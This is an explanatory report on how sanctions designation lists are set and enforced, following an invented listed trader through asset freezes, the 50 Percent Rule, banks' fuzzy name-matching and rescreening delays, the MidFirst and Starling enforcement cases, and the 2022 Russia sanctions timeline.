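# Automated sanctions screening and the power of those who control designation lists

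## What is a designation list, and who decides who is on it?

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a government or an international body places on trade and finance to punish or change someone's conduct. For much of the twentieth century they mainly targeted whole countries, but many now target named people, companies, ships and aircraft. A designation list is a published list of these names, and the official decision to add a name is called a designation, or listing. The best-known example is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (the SDN List), which the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the United States Treasury, maintains. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the UN Security Council also keep lists.

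Banks do most of the enforcing. They run software that compares their customers, and the parties to each payment, with the names on the lists, and they freeze or refuse any true match. This report examines the claim that a small group of officials can shut a person out of much of the financial system with one decision, because thousands of institutions use software to carry it out. If this is right, it matters because rulers have usually needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse or delay. Software removes some of the chances to do so, and more capable AI might remove more.

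List controllers are the officials who decide which names to add or remove. The invented case of Marta Velden, a Swiss commodities trader who lives in Singapore, illustrates what they control. She has a dollar account at a Singapore bank, a brokerage account in New York and a quarter of the shares in a shipping company. OFAC then adds her to the SDN List.

### What the listing does to her

The main legal effect is blocking, also called an asset freeze. It binds every "US person", which means citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone inside the United States, and US companies with their foreign branches. Velden's New York broker must now hold her shares and refuse to deal with her. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), she still owns her property but loses the normal powers of ownership, such as selling, withdrawing or transferring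 it. Cash goes into a separate interest-bearing account in the United States.

Legally, this is very different from confiscation, but Velden may hardly notice the difference, because her money stays frozen until OFAC removes her from the list, the government ends the whole sanctions programme, or OFAC permits a release. If a payment is already on its way, the bank that receives the order must pay the money into a blocked account, and nobody may cancel or amend the order without OFAC's authorisation, according to *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, the sanctions chapter of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council's manual for US bank examiners. OFAC does not warn its targets beforehand, because they could then move their money, so Velden can object, by petition or in court, only after the freeze.

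Banks buy sanctions screening software because of strict liability, even though no specific regulation requires a US bank to run a sanctions compliance programme, as FFIEC acknowledges. OFAC's basic requirement is only that nobody break the rules, but it can impose a civil penalty on a bank that neither knew nor had reason to know that it was dealing with a listed person. Criminal penalties require wilfulness. According to OFAC, the maximum civil penalty under the main sanctions statute in January 2025 was $377,700 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was larger. Each payment can count as a separate violation, and OFAC has ten years to act on most of them.

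In practice, OFAC has discretion over how it responds to a violation, and it often has reason to be lenient. It can close a case with a cautionary letter or no action, it counts a good compliance programme in a bank's favour, and it may halve the base penalty if the bank reports itself. A single missed match therefore seldom ruins anyone. But a compliance officer deciding how sensitive to make the software still has good reason to flag too much rather than too little, because a bank can be penalised for a violation it didn't know about, and diligence can reduce the penalty.

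Sanctions reach more people and companies than the list names. Under the 50 Percent Rule, an entity that blocked persons own by half or more is also blocked, whether or not it is listed. The current version dates from August 2014, when OFAC issued its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons*. The important change was that the holdings of different blocked persons are now added together. The law firm Crowell noted at the time, in *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership*, that this reversed OFAC's earlier answers on the Russia sanctions. Velden's 25 percent of the shipping company would not have been enough to block it. If a second blocked person, even one Velden has never met, holds another 25 percent, the company is blocked.

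Indirect ownership also counts. Suppose Velden owns 50 percent of a holding company, which owns 50 percent of a warehouse. Under OFAC's rule, the holding company is blocked because she owns half of it, and the warehouse is blocked because a blocked company owns half of it, even though her share of the warehouse is only a quarter. A bank therefore cannot find everyone it must refuse by matching names against the list. It also needs ownership data, which is often poor, and listed people know this. According to the law firm Davis Polk, an OFAC advisory on sham transfers reports "numerous instances" of blocked persons moving property into opaque legal structures while keeping an interest in it.

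A licence is permission to do what the sanctions would otherwise forbid. A specific licence goes to a named applicant for a particular transaction; Velden might ask for one to pay a creditor out of her frozen account. A general licence is public and covers anyone who meets its terms. In Britain, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the Treasury unit that does similar work, issued 19 general licences and made 904 specific licensing decisions in 2024–25, according to OFSI's annual review.

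Licences are a large part of the list controllers' power. On 9 October 2026 the United States listed the International Criminal Court (ICC), the court in The Hague that tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. The National Law Review reports that OFAC issued four general licences the same day. The broadest allows salaries, rent, insurance and member states' contributions to continue until 7 April 2027. The State Department has said that it may adjust that licence depending on whether member states make "meaningful progress" on American concerns. The court can therefore keep paying its staff, but the same few officials who listed it can tighten or loosen the restrictions while it stays on the list, or let the licence lapse.

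### Who has to agree

How few they are depends on whose list it is.

| List | Who must agree to a listing | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The President declares an emergency and sets criteria; Treasury or State Department officials then choose the names | "Reason to believe" that the person meets the criteria |
| European Union | The 27 member governments in the Council, with none voting against | Reasons that rest on a "sufficiently solid factual basis", a test from the EU's courts |
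| United Kingdom | One minister, usually the Foreign Secretary | "Reasonable grounds to suspect" involvement in conduct that the regulations name |
| UN Security Council | All 15 members of the relevant committee, by consensus | No single test for all committees; the proposing state submits its case and no member objects |

In the United States, the President issues an executive order setting out who may be listed, and officials then apply it to particular people and organisations. Most programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets the President restrict dealings once he has declared a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The ICC order, which President Trump signed on 6 February 2025, declared an emergency over the court's efforts to investigate or prosecute Americans and citizens of certain allies. Without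 needing a vote in Congress, the State Department used the order against judges, prosecutors and Palestinian organisations, and twenty months later against the court as a whole.

The paperwork for a US listing is brief. A notice that OFAC (2026) published in May bases the listings on "OFAC's determination" that the legal criteria were met. A January notice from OFAC (2026) carries only the office director's signature, though investigators build a file and government lawyers and other departments usually review it before he signs. All of them work for the executive branch and answer to the President who wrote the criteria.

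Britain's system is about as concentrated, and another government's listing can serve as grounds for a British one. Since 2022, a minister has been able to list someone urgently without first meeting the usual test, provided that the United States, the EU, Canada or Australia has already listed that person and the minister considers the step to be in the public interest. The listing lapses after 56 days unless the minister extends it for another 56 days or shows that it meets the usual test.

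By contrast, any EU government can keep a name off the EU list, and any of the fifteen members of a Security Council committee, including Russia and China, can keep one off the UN list. Hungary blocked the listing of Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, in 2022 when the other EU governments were ready to add him. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026) announced in March that one man had been added to the terrorism list, the kind of target on which rival powers can still agree. "A small group decides" is therefore a fair description of the American and British lists, but it fits the European list less well, and the UN list only if fifteen governments with competing interests count as a small group.

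None of the four systems requires a criminal conviction or a criminal standard of proof. How alarming that is depends partly on what officials have to show. If they needed reason to believe that Velden had personally shipped missile parts, they would still need fairly specific evidence, but the criteria are often broader than that. OFAC divides them into conduct and status, and status can mean a government post or a close family tie to a blocked person. Most programmes also cover anyone who gives "material support" to someone already listed. Velden could therefore be listed because of whom she married, or because her firm sold fuel to a listed customer, and officials could easily have reason to believe either. The breadth of the criteria probably gives those who control the lists more discretion than the low standard of evidence does.

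### How long the lists are

Official figures exist for the size of most lists, but they are not directly comparable. OFSI counted 4,733 designations in its review for 2024–25, of which 2,113 concerned Russia. The list it was counting closed on 28 January 2026, when the UK Sanctions List became the only source for British designations (UK Government, *Moving to a single list for UK sanctions designations*, 2026). The UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Consolidated List* included 684 individuals and 193 entities as of March 2025. The Council of the EU put the number of people and entities under its Ukraine-related measures at more than 2,500 in 2025, and the complete EU list is longer.

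OFAC says only that the SDN List contains "thousands of names". In unofficial counts of its data file from spring 2026, the website Good Claude Hunting found 18,698 entries, including ships and aircraft, and AI Analytics' *OFAC Specially Designated Nationals (SDN)* found about 19,680. The two copies were taken roughly a month apart, but OFAC added only 164 individuals and entities in all of May, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's bulletin *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026). The gap therefore probably comes from different ways of counting, and neither count is very reliable beyond its first digit or two.

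New US listings rose from 880 in 2017 to over 3,000 in 2024, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries*. They fell to 1,764 in 2025, according to *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026) by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The Biden administration made 442 of those in its last weeks. About three-quarters of the Trump administration's listings that year rested on Iran-related authorities, and only 74 named Russians, compared with about 1,500 a year over the previous three years. The same office made both sets of listings under the same statute, so a change of President was enough to change who was listed.

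### Why a US listing reaches a bank in Singapore

Velden's bank in Singapore is not a US person, and Singapore's law does not require it to follow the SDN List. Although the list is a national measure, it still affects the bank, mainly because of how dollar payments move between banks.

Suppose she asks the bank to send $200,000 to a supplier in Istanbul. The two banks usually cannot send dollars to each other directly. Each keeps a dollar account, called a correspondent account, at a bank in the United States, and the payment moves money from one of these accounts to the other. The instruction, with Velden's name in it, therefore goes through New York, and a US person briefly holds the money. FFIEC uses this situation as its example of a payment that a US bank must block even though it starts and ends offshore. The supplier is not paid, Velden's account in Singapore has been debited $200,000,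 and the money sits in a frozen account in a country that neither Velden nor the supplier has any connection with.

A cautious bank might respond by handling her business in other currencies, but it would still face two risks. First, foreigners can be liable for causing a US person to break the rules, for example by sending a payment through New York with the listed party's name left out. OFAC can demand large sums from companies based abroad. According to Hughes Hubbard's bulletin, it imposed a civil penalty of $275 million on a multinational headquartered in India in May 2026. Second, the bank could face secondary sanctions, which target foreigners for dealings that may not involve any American. OFAC can list the foreign bank itself for material support, or bar US banks from holding correspondent accounts for it. OFAC notes that explicit threats of this kind were once limited to a few programmes,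 such as the one on Iran, and have become more common.

Velden brings the bank some fees, but losing its correspondent accounts would end its dollar business for every customer. The bank will very likely close her account even if a lawyer advises that keeping it would be legal. Refusing dealings that the law does not forbid is called over-compliance. OFAC can have this effect without threatening this particular bank or even knowing that it exists.

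The UN list formally has a wider reach than the American list, since every member state must enforce it. But no UN agency freezes accounts, as the screening vendor Sanctions Checklist points out in *UN Security Council Consolidated Sanctions List*. Each state implements the list through its own laws and supervisors, with varying diligence. Most of the world's banks have no legal duty to follow the American list, yet many comply without waiting for their governments to act.

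The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the standard theory of this in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks grow unevenly. New banks join where most other banks already are, because that is cheapest and most useful, so over time most traffic comes to pass through a handful of hubs. Companies built these hubs for efficiency, not coercion, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what goes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main financial case is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. The United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist finance after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

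In their account, a state needs both the hub on its territory and domestic institutions that can give the hub orders. They use the internet as an example: American agencies could collect enormous amounts of data from the companies at its centre, but lacked the kind of legal apparatus for shutting foreigners out that IEEPA and an office with a designation list provide in finance. People who retell the theory as a story about the dollar tend to leave out this second condition. It matters here because it means the power depends on a legal arrangement that a legislature made and could change, as well as on a network that nobody planned.

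The theory also has an obvious weakness, which Farrell and Newman recognise, because every use of a chokepoint gives those it cuts off a reason to build a way around it. How far they have succeeded is an empirical question, and the answer differs greatly between a large state and a single trader.

Chokepoint theory explains only how a government reaches people abroad, where its law does not apply. The government needs no chokepoint at home. If Velden were an American living in Chicago, every bank within her reach would already be a US person with a duty to block her. IEEPA's requirement of a foreign threat makes such listings unusual but does not rule them out. CNAS mentions the American wife of a Russian oligarch among the people OFAC removed from the SDN List in 2025.

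## How does one listing reach thousands of institutions, and how long does it take?

OFAC publishes Marta Velden's name once and does not need to know where she keeps her money. Its work is the same whether ten banks fetch the list or ten thousand. The banks do the remaining work, which accounts for most of the delay.

### From OFAC's website to the bank's software

OFAC publishes the SDN List as a PDF for people to read and as data files for computers. OFAC's *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists* describes the simplest files as plain tables, with main names in one table and addresses and aliases in others that link back to it. Velden's entry might be one row for her name, two for other spellings and one for her address in Singapore. OFAC also publishes the changes separately, in what its *Sanctions List Service* calls delta files, so a bank can find the new names without comparing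 two whole lists.

OFAC emails subscribers when it updates the list, but a person or, more often, a program still has to load the new data into the bank's screening software. OFAC (2023) gave users a year's notice before retiring an old file server because it knew that many of them had automated their downloads. Some downloads broke anyway when OFAC moved to a new service in May 2024. According to Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Alerts Users About Error Message With New Sanctions List Service* (2024), the new host refused requests that did not identify the program making them. After a failure like this, the screening software may carry on normally with an outdated list.

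Many downloads also run on a timetable. Middesk, an American company that checks businesses for lenders and others, fetches the OFAC lists at 3:00 a.m. Pacific time each day and has them in its database by about 3:30, according to its *Screen for sanctions*. If OFAC listed Velden at noon in Washington, Middesk would have her name about eighteen and a half hours later. The company says it catches updates "almost immediately" because it assumes the government refreshes its data at 2:00 a.m., but OFAC also lists people in the middle of the day, as it did in the MidFirst case below.

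A British listing could even take legal effect before the name reached the list that banks downloaded. OFSI aimed to update that list within one working day of a new listing coming into force, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Starling Bank. (The FCA is the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British banks.)

Once the bank has the new list, its software can look for Velden among the bank's customers and in its payments. Customer screening compares the names of account holders with the list when they open an account and then at intervals, because a customer may be added to the list later. The time between two checks of the whole customer base is the rescreening interval. Payment screening compares the parties to a payment with the list before the bank executes the payment.

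### How similar is similar enough?

The software gives each pair of names a similarity score and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. Exact matching would miss too much. Velden's bank may have her as "Martha", as "M Velden" or with her surname first, and an Arabic, Russian or Chinese name can have many Latin spellings.

One common measure is Jaro-Winkler similarity, which counts the characters that two names share in roughly the same positions and adds a bonus if they begin alike. Weisstein, in *Jaro-Winkler Distance*, sets out the formula in two steps. The first is

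J = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) / 3

where a and b are the lengths of the two names, m is the number of matching characters, and t is half the number of matching characters that appear in a different order. Two characters match only if they are the same and not too far apart, which for 12-character names means at most five places. The second step adds the bonus:

W = J + 0.1 × p × (1 − J)

where p is the number of identical characters at the start, up to four. The bonus usually applies only when J is above 0.7.

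Suppose a bank has a customer called Marta Selden, who has no connection to Marta Velden. Both names have 12 characters, counting the space, and 11 of them match in the right order. J is therefore (11/12 + 11/12 + 1)/3, or 0.944. The first four letters are the same, so W is 0.944 + 0.4 × 0.056, or 0.967. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, the two names score 97.

Another bank might have the real Velden in its records as "M Velden". All eight characters match, but the listed name has 12, so J is (8/8 + 8/12 + 1)/3, or 0.889. Only the first character counts towards the bonus, which brings W to 0.900. The right woman therefore scores 90, which is lower than the wrong woman's score of 97.

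| Name in the bank's records | Who it is | Whole-name score | Alert at 95? | Alert at 85? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martha Velden | The listed person | 98 | Yes | Yes |
| Marta Selden | Someone else | 97 | Yes | Yes |
| M Velden | The listed person | 90 | No | Yes |
| Velden Marta | The listed person | 39 | No | No |

No threshold lets the bank stop "M Velden" without also stopping Selden. At 95, it stops Selden's payments but lets "M Velden" through. At 85, it catches "M Velden" but also stops Selden and many other people whose names are slightly less similar to the listed name than hers is.

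The problem in the last row of the table is easier to fix. According to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, the agency's free search page also compares each part of a name with the parts of listed names, using Jaro-Winkler together with Soundex, which codes words by how they sound. The page then reports the higher of the whole-name score and the combined score for the parts. "Velden Marta" matches perfectly when compared by parts. The page may now show different scores from those in the table, because OFAC added another algorithm in January 2021. OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021) tells users to repeat any tests they ran on the old version.

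OFAC does not recommend a threshold because it says each user must judge its own risk. In practice, the vendor's default probably matters a great deal. Most customers of one trade-screening product set the threshold at 80, according to Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine*, and OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* describes a matching model designed for a default threshold of 0.7. These numbers are not directly comparable because each product computes its scores differently.

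Allen and Hatfield (2025), two members of the Federal Reserve Board's staff, ran the best test of this trade-off in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* They paired each of 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists with an exact copy, a plausible variant, a deceptive lookalike and something unrelated. For "Havin Bank Limited", the variant was "Havin Bank Ltd" and the lookalike "Haven Banking Co." On average, the conventional matching methods gave variants and lookalikes similar scores. Raising the alert threshold from 80 to 95 made a larger share of alerts correct but sharply reduced the share of true matches caught.

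Allen and Hatfield left personal names out of their test, and the organisations they used came from ten countries that use the Latin alphabet. They note that tidying up names before comparing them works less well for names transliterated from Russian, Arabic, Chinese or Farsi, which are the most common source languages on OFAC's lists. Conventional software therefore probably does worse on real lists than it did in their test.

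OFAC's search page scores only the name. In June 2026, OpenSanctions added an imitation of it that can also subtract points when the country or date of birth differs. If Marta Selden were twenty years older than Velden, this would prevent a false match, provided that both the bank's records and the list entry included a date of birth.

### From the alert to the frozen account

An alert does not automatically freeze assets. When a payment triggers one, the bank holds the payment while a reviewer compares other details, such as date of birth, nationality and address, with the list entry. Under the FFIEC's instructions for US bank examiners, staff outside the business line should decide whether the match is real, so that the people who earn money from a customer do not also clear that customer. Under the same instructions, examiners check how the bank handled a sample of dismissed alerts.

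If the match is real, the bank moves Velden's money into a blocked account. If a forbidden payment involves no property of a listed person, there is nothing to freeze, so the bank refuses the payment. In both cases, the bank must report to OFAC within ten business days and include copies of the payment instructions or other documents, according to OFAC's *If I reject a transaction or block property*. An interim rule from OFAC (2024) generally requires banks to file these reports electronically.

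Banks freeze accounts first and report them to OFAC afterward, up to two weeks later. In an ordinary seizure, officials have to find the property before they can take it. Here, Velden could have accounts that OFAC doesn't know about until the banks report them.

### Fourteen days at MidFirst Bank

The best-documented example of a delay is at MidFirst Bank in the United States, described in an enforcement release (OFAC, 2022). On 21 September 2020, at 12:36 p.m. Eastern time, OFAC listed two people under its sanctions on the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Both had accounts at MidFirst. Between 2:00 and 5:48 p.m. that day, the bank processed five transactions for them totalling $604,000. Over the next two weeks it processed another 29, totalling $9,879.02. It blocked the accounts on 5 October, when its screening vendor reported the match.

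MidFirst's vendor checked the whole customer base only once a month, though MidFirst thought it did so every day. The vendor's daily check covered only new customers and existing ones whose details, such as an address, had changed. MidFirst also ran its own monthly check of existing customers, which might have caught the mistake, but it happened to fall on the same day as the vendor's.

OFAC found that MidFirst had broken the law but imposed no fine. It faulted the bank because MidFirst had reason to know about the monthly schedule, and because leaving the accounts open for two weeks could have allowed the money to be moved out. It also considered, in the bank's favour, that two of the largest transactions, together worth $400,000, only moved money between one person's accounts at MidFirst. In November 2020 the bank began rescreening all its customers whenever OFAC changed the list, and a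 month later the vendor began rescreening more often too.

OFAC presented the case as a lesson about understanding what one buys from a vendor. The timing also suggests that even daily screening would have been too slow to stop most of the money. The first transaction came at least 84 minutes after the listing, and about 98 percent of the money moved within six hours of it. Screening daily instead of monthly, with an overnight check, would have shortened the breach from fourteen days to less than one. It would have stopped the 29 small payments, which made up less than 2 percent of the money, but none of the five large transactions.

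It is unclear whether the two people knew about the listing that afternoon. Most of the money stayed inside the bank, and someone rushing to hide it would probably have moved it elsewhere. But a person who did know would have had time to empty the accounts.

### How long should a new name take to spread?

A simple model shows how much of this delay comes from routine rescreening. Suppose every bank rescreens its customers every T days, and the banks' schedules are evenly spread. When a new name is listed, a randomly chosen bank's next check is equally likely to come at any time in the following T days. The share of banks that have checked the name after t days is therefore t/T, until it reaches 1, and the average wait is T/2.

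| Time since the listing | Checked, if monthly (T = 30) | Checked, if fortnightly (T = 14) | Checked, if daily (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.8% | 1.8% | 25% |
| 1 day | 3.3% | 7.1% | 100% |
| 7 days | 23% | 50% | 100% |
| 14 days | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average wait | 15 days | 7 days | 12 hours |

MidFirst's fourteen days were about average for a bank that screens monthly. Of 3,000 such banks, 100 would have checked the new name within a day. If they had screened daily, all 3,000 would have checked it within a day, and the average wait would have been one-thirtieth as long.

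The model underestimates the delay from daily screening because it leaves out the wait for a bank to load the latest list. If a bank loads the list once a day and rescreens once a day, at unrelated times, the two waits add up to 24 hours on average and 48 at most. A bank can avoid most of this extra delay by screening as soon as it has loaded the list, which requires only a change in scheduling.

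The even spread is also unrealistic because banks and vendors tend to run large jobs at night, as Middesk does. A name that OFAC publishes at noon probably reaches many of them at around the same time the following night. The average across all banks hardly matters to the person on the list. Velden has accounts at two institutions, and what she can do with her money in the meantime depends on when those two next run their checks.

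Monthly screening intervals more likely come from old contracts, cautious scheduling and the cost of reviewing alerts than from slow computers. The conventional methods in Allen and Hatfield's speed test needed about seven milliseconds for 400 comparisons. At that rate, comparing two new names with 3.5 million customers takes about two minutes. Real systems also compare aliases and parts of names, but even a hundred times as much work would take less than four hours. Checking all those customers against the whole SDN List would take a single processor roughly two weeks, though a bank can split the job among many machines. A bank that checks only the changes could in principle finish within minutes of loading them.

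Payment screening can block a newly listed person before the bank's next customer check. If Velden tries to send money, her bank compares her name with the list it has loaded at that moment. The delay is therefore the time the bank takes to load the updated list, even if it rescreens its customers only once a month. Her account may stay open for weeks while she cannot pay anyone from it.

Several banks may also screen the same payment. Her $200,000 for the supplier in Istanbul could pass through her own bank, the supplier's bank, and a US correspondent for each. Suppose each of the four has a 50 percent chance of having loaded her name, independently of the others. The chance that all four miss it is one in sixteen, so the payment fails about 94 percent of the time. Banks that share a vendor will tend to be late together, which would lower that figure. Still, a cross-border payment is much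 harder to get through than the average bank's delay would suggest.

But payment screening checks only the payments routed through it. It may not cover a transfer between two accounts at the same bank, like the $400,000 at MidFirst, and a cash withdrawal has no other party to check. It also fails if the payment carries the name of an unlisted company that Velden controls. OFAC does not say in its release whether MidFirst screened payments at all, or why the remaining $204,000 went through that afternoon.

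### How fast the law requires banks to be

American law sets no deadline for checking a new name. Asked whether a bank had to scan a new customer's name at once or could wait 24 hours for its vendor's report, OFAC (2002) answered that banks had no legal duty to use software or to scan at all. It said the important thing was "not to conclude transactions before the analysis is completed".

Twenty years later, OFAC took the same position in the MidFirst case, writing that each bank should decide how often to screen based on its own risk and that no single approach suits every bank. MidFirst had still broken the law with its first transaction at 2:00 p.m. A bank may choose to screen monthly, but because liability is strict, the law in effect requires it to comply immediately. Each bank decides how much to spend on reducing the delay.

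European Union law sets a timetable, but only for some payments. *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) amended the rules for the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), the common system for euro payments. Banks that offer ordinary euro transfers must also offer instant ones at any hour of any day, and the money must reach the recipient within ten seconds.

Ten seconds is not long enough for a person to review an alert. Many European banks used to screen both parties to every transfer. According to the regulation's recitals, which explain the lawmakers' reasons, the software flagged a very large number of transfers, most of them wrongly, and banks rejected the payments because nobody could check them in time. The lawmakers decided to have banks check their customers instead of each payment.

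The new Article 5d requires a bank to check all its customers immediately after any new or amended EU asset freeze enters into force, and at least once every calendar day (Better Regulation, *Article 5d Screening of PSUs by PSPs that offer instant credit transfers*, 2024). During an instant transfer, neither bank may check again whether the payer or the recipient is subject to an EU asset freeze. If both banks have done the required checks, a second check should find nothing new.

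The rule has applied to banks in the euro area since 9 January 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening*. Member states must set the maximum fine for a breach at no less than 10 percent of a company's annual turnover, or €5 million for an individual. In the model above, T can be no longer than one day, and the duty to check immediately should bring the actual wait well below T/2. Article 5d does not define "immediately" in minutes or hours, which matters because a customer can move her money in ten seconds.

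The prohibition covers only EU asset freezes. Hogan Lovells points out that European banks often need to screen against the American and British lists too, and the regulation leaves them free to comply with those sanctions. A bank in Frankfurt may therefore check an instant payment against the American SDN List, even though EU law forbids it to check the same payment against the EU's own list. The law firm advises banks to think carefully before running such checks, which could bring back the false alerts that the regulation was meant to remove.

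Article 5d makes transfers faster by removing a duplicate check. Under the old practice, if Velden's bank failed to recognise her, the recipient's bank might still have done so. With an instant transfer, the recipient's bank has to rely on her bank's screening.

### A screen that checked 39 names out of 3,088

Banks do not always deserve that trust. Starling Bank, an app-based British bank not subject to EU law, had about 3.6 million customers in 2023. According to the FCA, Starling set up its screening software wrongly in July 2017. Until January 2023, the software compared individual customers only with people on the British list who had UK citizenship or residency, which was 39 people out of 3,088, or about 1.3 percent.

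Starling rescreened its customers every 14 days, so the average wait for those 39 people was a week. Its software did not check for the other 3,049, so rescreening would never have found them. The model therefore needs another term, so that the share of listed names a bank has checked is t/T multiplied by the fraction of the list its software uses. Shortening T does little good if that fraction is close to zero. During this period, on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the FCA wrote to thousands of firms, including Starling, to remind them to screen against the most recent list.

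In March 2021 the FCA told Starling that, contrary to Starling's own policy, it was comparing customers only with listed people known to live in or have links to Britain. That sounds very much like the fault that Starling's compliance staff identified nearly two years later.

After correcting the software, Starling rescreened 3.5 million customers in two weeks in February 2023. This produced about 48,000 alerts, or one for every 73 customers, and revealed that at least one listed person had opened an account. Starling's payment screening was also poor, because it did not cover all international payments and used a tool designed for checking customers. When Starling checked nearly four million past payments, the software raised 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments, and the review found a number of possible breaches.

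The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426 in September 2024, after a 30 percent discount for settling. The fine was partly for weak sanctions screening and partly for opening more than 54,000 accounts for high-risk customers after Starling had agreed not to. The FCA does not enforce sanctions itself, but it can punish a bank for being unable to comply with them, regardless of what money actually passed through. MidFirst, by contrast, paid no penalty for 34 transactions that the law forbade.

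Starling could have noticed the fault much earlier, because its software raised no sanctions alerts for individual customers between 1 July 2022 and 30 January 2023. A bank of that size should get a steady stream of false positives even if none of its customers is under sanctions. But Starling did not track how many alerts its software raised, and it had no regular procedure for testing whether the screen worked.

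## How fast and how completely did the 2022 Russia designations work?

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Starling's software was still checking customers against 39 names. Over the next six weeks the United States, the EU and Britain listed most of Russia's large banks, its president and hundreds of its politicians and businesspeople, which tested banks' screening on a larger scale than any earlier round of sanctions.

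The common claim that sanctions like these work within hours could refer to preparing a listing, publishing it, blocking the property or hurting the target economically. In 2022, these happened at different speeds. Officials published some listings on the day of the invasion, but left Russia's largest bank off the SDN List for another six weeks. Many British firms fell behind in reviewing the alerts that followed. Immobilizing the reserves of Russia's central bank, by far the largest sum, did not depend on name screening.

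### Six weeks from VTB to Sberbank

| Announced in 2022 | By | Measure | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February | United States | Blocking of two state-owned banks, VEB and Promsvyazbank | At once |
| 24 February | United States | Blocking of VTB and three other financial institutions | At once |
| 24 February | United States | Order to close Sberbank's correspondent accounts | 26 March |
| 25 February | United States, EU, Britain | Listing of President Vladimir Putin and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov | At once |
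| 26 February | United States, EU and allies | Restrictions on the central bank's reserves | From 28 February |
| 26 February | United States, EU and allies | Removal of some Russian banks from SWIFT | 12 March |
| 15 March | Britain | Listing of more than 370 people and organisations | At once |
| 6 April | United States | Blocking of Sberbank and Alfa-Bank | At once |
| 8 April | EU | Asset freeze on VTB and three other banks | At once |

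The United States blocked VTB, Russia's second-largest bank, within hours of the invasion. Washington had threatened sanctions for months, so OFAC had almost certainly prepared the listing in advance. The VTB case therefore shows how quickly OFAC can publish a listing, but not how long it takes to prepare one, which OFAC does not disclose.

The designations also required fairly little legal work. On 22 February the Treasury Secretary issued a determination that, according to OFAC, authorised sanctions on anyone who operated or had operated in Russia's financial services sector. Officials then had to show only that a bank was Russian, which takes much less time than showing that it paid for weapons.

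On the day of the invasion, the U.S. Treasury (2022) announced that Russia's ten largest financial institutions were under American restrictions. The restrictions varied widely in severity. The United States blocked four institutions that day, including VTB, according to the National Law Review. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, faced milder restrictions. American banks had 30 days to close its correspondent accounts and would then have to reject its payments instead of freezing the money, the ABA Banking Journal reported.

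OFAC normally avoids warning its targets. But it gave Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, a month's notice and then blocked it only on 6 April, together with Alfa-Bank, the largest private bank, as reported in regreport.info's *Largest private, state-owned Russian banks, subsidiaries earn full blocking sanctions* (2022). That was 41 days after OFAC blocked VTB. The Treasury's reason for the milder treatment, quoted by the law firm Akerman, was that Sberbank held about a third of all bank assets in Russia and was uniquely important to the economy.

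Even the blocking of VTB had exceptions. OFAC issued eight general licences with the measures of 24 February, according to Thompson Hine's *OFAC Further Expands Sanctions Against Belarus and Russia's Financial Sectors* (2022). One let energy payments involving VTB and several other banks continue until late June, because European countries were still buying Russian oil and gas. Sberbank was not blocked until April, although software could have blocked it just as easily in February. Officials delayed because they were unsure how much damage they wanted to cause, including to their own side.

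### Why the SWIFT removals took two weeks

Allied governments announced on 26 February that they would remove selected Russian banks from SWIFT. The legal text, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022), is dated 1 March. It appeared in the EU's official journal the next day and took effect on 12 March, two weeks after the announcement. The Shipowners' Club, a marine insurer, told its members in *Russian Banks Banned from SWIFT* (2022) that the EU had allowed the ten days after publication so that SWIFT and European businesses could adapt.

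Disconnecting the banks from SWIFT was probably technically easy. SWIFT gives every bank on its network its own code and can disconnect a bank centrally, so nobody has to compare names or review alerts. In principle, this is faster than sending a name to thousands of institutions and waiting for each to act. But many companies had contracts and payments in progress with these banks, and an immediate cut-off would have hurt those companies too.

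It is unclear how much the removal of seven Russian banks from SWIFT in 2022 added to existing sanctions. SWIFT had become the basis for most global financial transactions, according to *Russia's war on Ukraine* (Stamegna and Boehm, 2022), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. But all seven banks were already on Western asset-freeze lists, as US Trade Monitor's *EU Imposes Measure to Remove 7 Russian Banks from SWIFT Network* (2022) points out. American banks already had to refuse VTB's business, whether or not it could send them messages.

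The removal from SWIFT mattered more for banks that had no legal duty to freeze the assets, such as those in India or Turkey. It also mattered inside the EU, which did not freeze the assets of VTB, Otkritie, Novikombank and Sovcombank until 8 April. For almost four weeks, European law forbade SWIFT to carry VTB's messages but did not require a bank in Frankfurt to freeze VTB's money. Sberbank was not among the original seven banks and stayed on SWIFT until June.

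### How many names?

The EU's published total of people under its Ukraine-related measures rose from 555 on 23 February to 877 on 15 March and 1,091 on 8 April. Britain added more than 370 names on one day in March. These numbers are hard to compare, and they are a poor measure of how much money the listings reached.

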